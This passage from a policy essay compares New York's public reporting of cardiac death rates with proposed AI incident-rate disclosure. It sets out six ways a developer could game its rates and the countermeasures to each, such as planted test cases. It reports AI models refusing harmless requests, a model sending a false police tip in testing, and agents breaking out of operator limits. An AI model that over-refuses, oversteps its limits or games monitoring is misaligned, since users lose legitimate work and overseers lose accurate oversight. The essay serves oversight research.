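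(3.09 ÷ 1.84) × 1.56% = 2.6%

Lenox Hill's 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 5.1%, so the hospital may have been no worse than average. Only one of the state's 38 hospitals differed significantly from the statewide rate that year: University Hospital in Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died.

Hospitals supply the data on which the state judges them, so the department looks for unusually common risk factors, compares the records with other state databases, and reads a sample of medical records. Hospitals must correct serious errors. These checks matter because some hospitals omitted patients who had died, according to a review by heart surgeons, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017).

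The state also began counting deaths after discharge if they happened within 30 days of surgery. It had originally counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a few days later was recorded as a survivor. Deaths after discharge made up about a fifth of the bypass deaths it counted in 2015.

The first public report, in December 1990, gave results for hospitals but not for surgeons. The newspaper *Newsday* sued the department and won access to the surgeons' figures (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996, *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*). From 1992 the state published them itself. Pennsylvania began publishing results for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

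### The fall in deaths

In 1994 Edward Hannan, who worked on the New York system, and his colleagues reported on 57,187 bypass patients at the state's 30 heart-surgery hospitals. Between 1989 and 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, credits the way the state used the data. Officials visited hospitals with poor results, brought in experts to advise them, and put some on probation until they agreed to change. At one hospital, 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients died in 1992. The hospital found that it had spent too little time stabilising such patients before surgery. After it changed this, all 54 of the next year's emergency patients survived.

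Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, looked for the same effect across New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first named them as significantly worse than average, hospitals each did about five fewer bypass operations a month, a drop of roughly 10%. Their risk-adjusted death rate, which had averaged 3.8% before they were named, fell by 1.2 percentage points.

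Some of that improvement was probably regression to the mean, since the state names hospitals whose results are unusually bad. But the hospital with the emergency patients had found and fixed a specific fault, so its improvement was probably not all due to chance.

The reports' contribution to the statewide fall is harder to determine because bypass surgery was getting safer elsewhere too. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which did not publish results at the time. According to Cutler and colleagues, the study found no significant difference between the two states' declines from 1990 to 1992. Massachusetts had only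 12 hospitals doing heart surgery, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

### Sicker patients, or better records of sickness?

New York's unadjusted death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. The rest of the 41% fall in the risk-adjusted rate came from the risk model. Its expected death rate rose by about a third over the same period because hospitals were reporting much sicker patients.

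Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995) doubted that patients had changed so much in so little time. Shahian and colleagues give their figures for the share of bypass patients with each risk factor:

| Risk factor | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain at rest or getting worse) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
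| Heart pumping weakly | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were exaggerating how sick their patients were. Doing so would raise a hospital's expected deaths and lower its risk-adjusted death rate, even if just as many patients died.

Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed its definitions of some risk factors, and that hospitals had recorded too few of them in 1989 because they were new to the system. The figures stabilized afterwards. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that most hospitals didn't cheat. But the 41% improvement would still be overstated, because the model's estimate of expected deaths for 1989 would have been too low, making the starting point look worse than it was. The improvement was 41% if patients really became as much sicker as the records suggest, and 21% if only the records changed.

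### Did surgeons turn patients away?

In a survey in Pennsylvania, Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996) found that 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients because of the published reports on death rates. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Doctors who dislike the reports have a reason to exaggerate their harm, but the cardiologists were describing other people's behaviour, and their answers matched the surgeons' own.

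If surgeons in New York were refusing patients, some patients might have gone elsewhere. Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues (1996) found that more high-risk patients left New York for bypass surgery after the reports began, but their evidence came from one hospital, the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Peterson and colleagues found that among all elderly bypass patients from New York, the share who had surgery in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. They also found that elderly New Yorkers became more likely to have bypass surgery after a heart attack.

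These results are compatible. Fewer patients could have left New York overall while more of the sickest went to Cleveland, and surgeons could have done more operations by accepting a larger number of healthy patients. Peterson's figures are good evidence that patients didn't leave the state in large numbers, but they can't rule out that surgeons turned away some of the small group of patients they had most reason to avoid.

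Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, argued that most earlier research had studied the wrong people. If a surgeon refuses to operate and the patient dies, the patient doesn't appear in any count of surgical deaths. Suppose 1,000 people need bypass surgery:

| | 800 healthier patients | 200 sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death with surgery | 2% | 10% |
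| Risk of death without surgery | 3% | 20% |

If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 people die and the surgical death rate is 3.6%. If they refuse the sicker patients, the surgical death rate falls to 2%, but total deaths rise to 56, including patients who were refused surgery. Risk adjustment removes the apparent improvement only if the model accounts for what makes those patients sicker.

Dranove and colleagues therefore studied all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack, about 1.8 million people from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack usually puts people in hospital, so surgeons can't choose who belongs to this group. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the reports began with the change in other states over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measured how sick patients were by how much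 hospital care they had needed in the year before the heart attack.

By this measure, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 4–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart-attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, so the change came from which patients surgeons chose to operate on. More heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, but the increase occurred only among those who had not been in hospital the year before.

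The sicker patients, who had been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their chance of returning with another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points. Their death rate rose by a statistically significant 0.8 points in the analysis that dated the reports' effect from 1993 in both states. The increase was smaller and not significant when New York's effect was dated from 1991.

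Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about a percentage point when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. Peterson and colleagues had found a fall of 0.7 points in deaths within 30 days. The same Medicare records make the reports look successful among people who had surgery but harmful among all the people who might have needed it.

But the size of the harm is hard to explain. Sicker patients had about 1.6 fewer angioplasties per 100 and about the same number of bypasses. (In an angioplasty, a doctor opens a blocked artery from inside, often with a balloon.) Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not explain 2.3 extra readmissions with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues think that delays and greater caution about all invasive treatment caused some of the harm. Comparing New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut,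 Maryland and New Jersey gives a more believable result, with about three fewer procedures and 1.5 extra heart-failure readmissions per 100 sicker patients.

Cutler and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from New York's records. After the state named certain hospitals as poor performers, those hospitals operated on fewer of the healthier patients but no fewer high-risk ones. This is some evidence that bad publicity did not make hospitals avoid difficult cases. But they only compared hospitals within New York, so they would have missed any increase in caution that all the state's hospitals shared.

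Dranove's study also found a possible benefit of the reports, as sicker heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. The study covered at most the first four years, which was too soon to see whether weak surgeons would improve or stop operating. The evidence for some selection in the early 1990s is fairly strong, because the surveys and the hospital records are consistent with each other. It is less certain how many patients were harmed and whether the harm lasted.

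### Why adjustment didn't reassure surgeons

Surgeons who avoided sick patients to protect their scores may not have needed to. In 1997 Hannan and colleagues compared 3,281 high-risk bypass patients in New York with 41,637 others. Nearly 16% of the high-risk patients died, compared with 2% of the rest, but after risk adjustment the rates were almost identical, at 2.94% and 3.02%. Including high-risk patients improved the risk-adjusted rates of half the hospitals.

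Later research found that surgeons who took difficult cases could even benefit from the models. Brian Englum and colleagues studied almost 495,000 bypass patients at 1,002 US sites from 2008 to 2010. The fifth of sites with the riskiest patients had 20% fewer deaths than the model predicted. The model slightly overpredicted deaths among the 1% of patients at highest risk, which may have helped these sites. They may also have been better at surgery, since skilled teams attract difficult cases.

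Shahian and colleagues take such results as evidence that the models protect surgeons well. Several of these researchers had helped develop or promote the models, but the studies are large and their results are consistent. Surgeons still had three reasons to be wary.

Even after risk adjustment, a surgeon's results depend partly on chance, which can be a reason to decline high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon has had four deaths, exactly as many as the model expected, and is considering a patient with a 30% risk of dying. If the patient dies, the ratio of actual to expected deaths becomes 5 ÷ 4.3 = 1.16. If the patient lives, it becomes 4 ÷ 4.3 = 0.93. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 1, so on average operating leaves the ratio unchanged. But one bad result could damage a career more than one good result would help it, and the surgeon can avoid that risk by declining.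 A single death has much less effect on the ratio of a hospital with thousands of patients, which is one reason Shahian and colleagues prefer reporting by hospital.

Surgeons can also notice risks that aren't in the model's data. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but a surgeon who examines them can tell that 20 are frail. The frail patients each have a 30% risk of dying in surgery and the others 10%. Because the records are identical, the model assigns every patient the average risk, 14%.

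| | Expected deaths | Actual deaths (on average) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who accepts all 100 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Surgeon who accepts only the 80 sturdier patients | 11.2 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Surgeon who accepts only the 20 frail patients | 2.8 | 6 | 2.14 |

The surgeons are equally skilled. A developer could do the same thing by turning away customers whose work looked riskier than their usage category suggested.

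The studies by Hannan and Englum can't rule this out, because a risk model is fitted only to patients who have had surgery. If nearly all surgeons refuse the frail patients, the model will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with this record. That estimate will be accurate for almost everyone who has surgery, so the model will pass any test based on those patients. But it will be unfair to a surgeon who accepts a frail patient, because it will put the patient's risk at 10% when it is really 30%.

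The last reason applies mainly to weaker surgeons. Dranove and colleagues point out that good and bad surgeons probably get similar results with healthy patients and differ more with sick ones. A weak surgeon who operates only on healthy patients is therefore hard to distinguish from a good one, even if the adjustment is perfect.

### Leaving out the sickest patients

New York had also been publishing death rates for angioplasty since the early 1990s. Doctors were especially worried about patients in *cardiogenic shock*, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to sustain the body. More than 40% of these patients die even with treatment, compared with fewer than 1% of patients who have a planned angioplasty. In 2006 the state began leaving the most severe shock cases out of its public figures. The Department of Health said it wanted doctors to accept these patients "without concern over a detrimental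 impact on their reported outcomes", and that it could not always tell from its data how great the risk was.

James McCabe, Robert Yeh and colleagues tested the effect in a 2016 *JAMA Cardiology* paper on 45,977 people who had a heart attack with shock between 2002 and 2012. About a quarter were in New York, and the rest were in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey, which had not made the same change. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, angioplasty became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in the other states. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

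Zimmet gives the unadjusted figures in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. The share of New York's shock patients who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. In Medical Xpress' *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting linked to improved outcomes* (2016), Yeh concluded that the change had altered what doctors did and might have improved public health.

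Yeh's first conclusion has better support than the second. If New York had followed the trend in the other states, about 33% of its shock patients would have had an angioplasty and 43% would have died. The state actually had about six more angioplasties and seven fewer deaths per 100 patients. To account for all seven, each extra angioplasty would have had to save more than one life. In the SHOCK trial, a randomized trial published in 1999, emergency treatment of blocked arteries saved about 13 more lives per 100 patients after six months than starting with drugs and other support. At that rate, six extra procedures would have saved fewer than one of the seven lives.

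Other care may have improved at the same time. Hospitals may also have started to record shock in milder cases, which would lower the death rate among shock patients even if no more of them survived. A separate study gives some reason to suspect this. New York doctors began testing the pressure inside shock patients' hearts much more often, although use of the test in heart-attack patients generally was falling. According to Zimmet, the test was one way to show that a patient qualified to be left out of the figures.

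That study was Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*. It also casts doubt on whether New York's angioplasty rate rose unusually fast. They matched 1,063 shock patients in New York with 1,063 similar ones in Michigan, which doesn't publish doctors' results:

| Shock patients who had an angioplasty | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
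|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

The rate rose by about 10 points in New York but by 17 in Michigan. McCabe's comparison covers far more patients and four states instead of one, so it deserves more weight, but the estimated benefit of the exclusion depends on the comparison chosen. In both studies, New York's doctors treated shock patients less often than doctors elsewhere, both before and after the change.

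The exclusion was also narrow. McCabe's figures imply that about 400 shock patients a year had angioplasties in New York after 2006, but the state excluded only about 140 a year from its reports in the first three years, so most still counted towards doctors' scores. Shahian and colleagues suggest that the change worked partly by making doctors feel that the system was fairer. When Hannan and colleagues compared results with and without shock patients, hospitals' and doctors' scores changed little overall. But 10–15% of the doctors who stood out under one rule did not stand out under the other, so individual doctors had some reason to worry.

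New York tried the remedy again in 2010, when it began leaving out some patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, studied 26,379 people who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest. These patients were 21% less likely to have an angioplasty in New York than in comparison states before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no clear effect on deaths either.

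### Two alternatives to exclusion

Massachusetts began reporting angioplasty deaths in 2003. By 2005, the share of its angioplasty patients who were in shock had fallen from 2.28% to 1.29%. The state kept such patients in its reporting but added a "compassionate use" category to its risk model for people in desperate condition, such as those still receiving CPR when the procedure began. From 2005 to 2007, the category covered only 96 of the 5,588 patients who were in shock or had the most serious type of heart attack. But 70% of the 96 died, accounting for more than a fifth of all deaths among the 5,588.

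By 2007, shock patients again made up 1.7% of the total. That suggests doctors had become more willing to treat them, though the evidence is weaker than McCabe's because there was no comparison state. This approach has the advantage of keeping deaths in the figures while giving doctors credit for the risk they took.

Doctors have an incentive to stretch special categories. In 2009, a panel of experts in Massachusetts accepted 71% of the cases that hospitals had labelled compassionate use. Hospitals could also ask the state to exclude exceptionally risky patients altogether, and the panel accepted only 7 of 26 such requests. Five years later it accepted 18%. Hospitals may have misunderstood the rules rather than gamed them, but either way the figures would have been wrong if nobody had read the records.

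Another option is to calculate death rates for everyone with an illness, whether or not they have a procedure. A surgeon can't improve this rate by refusing to operate, because the patient is still counted. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the early 1990s, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these reports changed who had surgery. But the reports relied on billing records, and doctors may have ignored them because the data were poor, so the finding is only weak evidence that the method works. The method also suits heart attacks better than illnesses with many possible treatments.

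### Evidence since then

Researchers have continued to find differences between states that publish doctors' results and states that don't. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) found that shock patients in states with public reporting had half the odds of being put on a mechanical heart pump and 19% higher odds of dying in hospital. The study can't show that reporting caused the extra deaths, because the states may differ in other ways. An earlier comparison, which the American College of Cardiology (2012) summarised, found that doctors in reporting states did fewer angioplasties, particularly on the sickest patients, but found no difference in overall deaths among heart attack patients. Some of the procedures doctors avoided may have had little chance of helping.

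New York has had more success defining a surgical death. A surgeon could in theory keep a dying patient alive past the 30-day cut-off, but *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that following bypass patients for 90 days did not change how the state's hospitals compared.

As surgery has become safer, deaths have become even less useful for telling providers apart. Pennsylvania rates any surgeon who did at least 30 bypass operations in the reporting period, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* (2021). If 2% of patients die, more than half of surgeons with 30 patients will have no deaths. Leaving out the sickest patients makes deaths even rarer, because it removes few patients but many of the deaths. In New York in 2011, only 0.65% of angioplasty patients died, excluding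 those who were in shock, were otherwise unstable or had just had a heart attack.

Patients also get the figures late. In April 2023, Northwell Health, which runs Lenox Hill, announced that newly released state reports rated the hospital among New York's best for certain kinds of heart surgery. The ratings covered 2017 to 2019, so anyone using them to choose a surgeon was relying on results that were three to six years old.

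## Collecting figures that are hard to game

New York's heart surgeons could protect their scores by turning away very sick patients, but the state decided which deaths counted and audited the hospitals' records. An AI developer chooses its customers, and it also decides what counts as an incident, runs the detectors and measures the exposure. That gives it at least six ways to lower its published rate without becoming safer.

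There appears to be no record of a developer using any of them on purpose to improve a published rate, perhaps because so few developers publish rates. In the table, "documented" means that the effect has already occurred at an AI developer, whatever the reason.

| Way to lower the rate | Trace it leaves | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing risky but legitimate users | More refusals, and less use in risky strata | Publish refusals by stratum, and test all models on the same harmless requests | Needless refusals documented at several developers; refusing to protect a score inferred from heart surgery |
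| Labelling use as riskier than it is | Rates fall in every stratum while the overall rate stays the same | Have an outsider label a random sample | Inferred from hospitals |
| Narrowing the definition of an incident | A sudden drop when the definition changes | Publish figures under both definitions for a year | An omission documented at OpenAI, which grouped the wiki episode with earlier cases; narrowing inferred from Apple's disengagement reports |
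| Monitoring less | Outsiders find a larger share of incidents, and detection takes longer | Plant test cases, and publish the share of traffic searched | Missed incidents documented at OpenAI and Anthropic; the effect of less data inferred from carmakers |
| Moving risky use to business customers or outside testers | Sales grow faster than the exposure reported | Count all use of a model, whoever runs it | Gaps in usage data documented at OpenAI; moving use into such gaps inferred from self-driving cars |
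| Padding the denominator with trivial use | Exposure grows faster than risky actions do | Count only tasks in which the incident could occur | Dilution documented in Anthropic's transcript search; deliberate padding is only a possibility |

### Refusing difficult work

Suppose a developer's agents do 9.5 million ordinary tasks with 4 incidents per million, and 500,000 security tasks with 100 per million. That makes 88 incidents, or 8.8 per million tasks. If the developer stops accepting security work, its rate falls by 55% to 4 per million, and the security researchers have to go elsewhere. If it also counts the refused requests as tasks, the rate falls to 3.8.

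Comparing rates within each stratum would show that ordinary tasks had not become safer. The comparison would help less if the developer refused only the most dangerous-looking security tasks, as a surgeon might refuse only the frailest patients.

Refusing is often the right decision, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of gaming. Researchers measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Justin Cui and colleagues, in *OR-Bench* (2025), used language models to generate 80,000 such prompts and tested 32 models from eight families. They added 600 harmful prompts so that a model could not look good by answering everything. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.9 between the two rankings.

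Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may distinguish the two kinds of request better. But the result shows why a low rate of harmful answers should be reported with the refusal rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic found a similar trade-off when they tested each other's models in 2025. Without web access, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models declined because they were unsure, not because the questions were dangerous, but either kind of refusal affects an error rate in the same way. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and another answers 95 and gets 19 wrong, the first makes about a third as many errors per question asked, even though both are wrong in 20% of the answers they give.

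An outside body should write the harmless requests used to compare developers and replace them regularly. A developer could train its model to accept a published set while still refusing similar requests from customers.

### Changing labels and definitions

A developer can lower the rate in every stratum by moving sessions between them. Suppose it has 8 million ordinary sessions with 41 incidents and 2 million high-risk sessions with 200. One million of the ordinary sessions are borderline and account for 20 of the 41 incidents. The developer now relabels those as high-risk:

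| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions: incidents per million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| High-risk sessions: incidents per million | 100 | 73.3 |
| All sessions: incidents per million | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Standardised to 80% ordinary, 20% high-risk | 24.1 | 17.1 |

The standardised rate falls by 29%, although the same 241 incidents happened in the same 10 million sessions. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues described this effect in lung cancer in 1985. Doctors using newer scans had found small areas where the disease had spread and moved those patients into more advanced stages, so survival within each stage improved partly because of the relabelling.

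Hospital readmissions in the United States are a measured example of how much recording can affect reported rates. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals if more patients return within 30 days than a risk model predicts. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell after Congress created the penalties in 2010. But at about the same time, Medicare changed its electronic claims format to let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. As in New York, patients looked sicker on paper, and this lowered the adjusted rates.

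*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody et al., 2019) found that adjusting for the new format removed 48% of the apparent fall in readmissions for the illnesses that the penalties covered. Hospitals did not have to cheat to produce this part of the fall, and the extra diagnoses may well have been accurate. AI developers could accidentally produce a similar apparent improvement when they upgrade the classifier that labels their sessions.

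Some critics also suspected hospitals of keeping returning patients "under observation", a status that does not count as a readmission. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that observation stays had become more common. But hospitals with larger increases in observation stays did not have larger falls in readmissions, so this practice probably explained little of the improvement. The researchers could check this only because Medicare kept records of observation stays. AI developers would need to keep similar records of the events they exclude.

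Definitions of AI incidents leave room for judgment too. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for instance through prompt injection.

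It makes sense to count hijacked agents separately from agents that misbehave unprompted, because the two problems need different fixes. But a developer that isn't sure why its agent misbehaved could reduce its count of unprompted incidents by blaming an attacker. If developers published both counts, an incident moved out of one would show up in the other.

### Incidents that developers don't see

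Late detection can make a recent period look safer than it was. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If the company had published its July incidents in August, it would have unknowingly left this one out. Developers should revise earlier figures as they find more incidents, and publish how long detection takes.

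They should also publish how many incidents outsiders found first. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), notes that companies disclosed some of this year's agent breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. Some outside discovery is normal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A rising share at one developer could mean that its monitoring is getting worse, or that it has made complaints easier to submit. Planted cases can help distinguish these explanations because they test the monitoring directly.

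A developer's choice of which uses to include can affect its reported incident rate as much as its monitoring does. For example, excluding exercises built by outside partners would have removed all four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should span the whole supply chain, so that it covers models people download and run themselves. Otherwise, a company could move its riskiest users to a downloadable model and no longer see any of their incidents.

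### What each developer would have to disclose

The example below covers three months at a fictional developer. It counts only incidents in which an AI system changes or deletes data without permission. It does not count refused requests as tasks.

| | Chats with file access | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Safety tests, including partners' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 40 million | 12 million | 3 million | 500,000 |
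| Share of tasks searched | 10%, at random | 50%, at random | 75% | 100% |
| Tasks flagged | 350 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 90 |
| Incidents confirmed by reviewers | 21 | 108 | 144 | 18 |
| Planted cases found | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Estimated incidents per million tasks | 6.3 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Same estimate under the previous definition | 6.3 | 24 | 110 | 50 |
| Median days from incident to detection | 3 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
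| Incidents that outsiders found first | 4 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Customers' requests refused | 0.4% | 1% | 6% | Not applicable |
| Harmless test requests refused | 1 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Not applicable |
| Tasks excluded from the search | None | None | 25%, under customers' contracts | None |

*Change of definition:* since the start of the period, the developer has not counted changes that a customer can undo within an hour.

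The estimated rates correct for unsearched tasks and missed incidents. For unattended agents, the developer confirmed 144 incidents in 75% of tasks and found 80% of its planted cases:

144 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.80 ÷ 3 million = 80 per million

That estimate is uncertain because finding 40 of 50 planted cases is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 66% to 90%, which would put the incident rate between 71 and 97 per million. The estimate also assumes that the 25% of tasks the developer could not search were as safe as the rest. If those unsearched tasks had twice as many incidents per task, the overall rate would be 100 per million.

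If the developer had reported 108 incidents per million unattended tasks in the previous three months, it could now use the new definition to announce a 26% improvement, even though its rate under the old definition has risen slightly, to 110. The new definition may be better, since a change that a customer can easily undo does little harm, but readers need the rate under both definitions to see what happened.

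The developer's unattended agents refused 9% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.5% in its chats, so some of its customers probably can't get legitimate work done. A rival with a slightly higher incident rate and far fewer needless refusals might be the better choice for them.

A full disclosure would also define the strata, give the dates of any changes to the detector or to the classifier that labels sessions, and report how an outsider labelled a sample of the same sessions. With fewer details, readers couldn't tell several of the six methods from a real improvement.

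Some of this information is sensitive. Attackers could learn which behaviour a detector tends to miss, and figures for a stratum with few customers might identify one of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers may therefore need to see details that the public can't.

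### Who could hold the records

Developers now hold nearly all the records, including the transcripts, and employ the staff who understand them, so they can search for incidents more thoroughly than anyone else. They also benefit most from a low incident rate, and none of them can check its rivals' figures.

An industry body could impose one format on its members. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

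Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

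A body run by the companies would have access to their expertise, but its members would decide how harshly to judge themselves. The companies already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use it are unclear. That is a reason to ask the new body to publish its results from the start.

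A government office could eventually compel every developer to report, including those that refuse to join an industry body. On October 15, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defence official Emil Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

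In November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. Its system also seems designed to give early warnings. Unless developers also report exposure, officials will have another incident count but no denominator for calculating rates.

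Government offices can lack independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to the White House. If politicians can influence an office that publishes companies' incident rates, readers may wonder whether a favoured company got gentler treatment.

An independent investigator could check developers' records without being a regulator. In October, Anthropic began giving researchers from the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six researchers work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

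Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. A Ukrainian account, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes these terms.

A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The ban on vetoes answers part of the objection about authority, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Six people can read only a tiny fraction of a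 large developer's transcripts.

Investigators don't need to read most of the sessions. Six people could write planted cases, relabel a random sample of sessions and check the list of exclusions. But METR's access at Anthropic can't show how the company compares with OpenAI or Google unless investigators apply the same checks at those companies too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

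None of the four could produce a fair comparison alone. Developers would have to collect the figures, and independent investigators would have to check them at every company. A government office is best placed to publish them, because only a government can require companies to take part. An industry body could help by agreeing on the strata and definitions sooner than a legislature would.

### GovAI's proposals

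*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara that the research organisation GovAI published on September 18, is about how to fix the existing reporting rules. Kara uses the Hugging Face breach to show what those rules miss. The breach fell below California's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

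GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal risk of reporting.
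7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would make figures harder to game. The second would stop developers from leaving out their own tests, and the fifth would let an investigator recount past incidents under a different definition. Better attribution would leave fewer incidents with no known developer. But none of the seven calls for developers to publish exposure, so they would help more with learning from incidents than with comparing developers.

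Reporting near misses would also create a lot of work. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting could burden companies and the authorities that receive the reports, and that there is no settled line between a near miss and an incident. Spending an hour on each of 20,000 reports would take about ten full-time reviewers a year. A government could afford that, but properly investigating even 1% of the reports would cost far more. Developers could instead submit summary figures for minor near misses and full reports for serious ones.

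Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, so chance affects their counts less. But people outside the company usually don't notice them, so the count depends even more on how hard the developer looks. This makes near misses risky to use for ranking companies, though they are valuable for finding weak safeguards.

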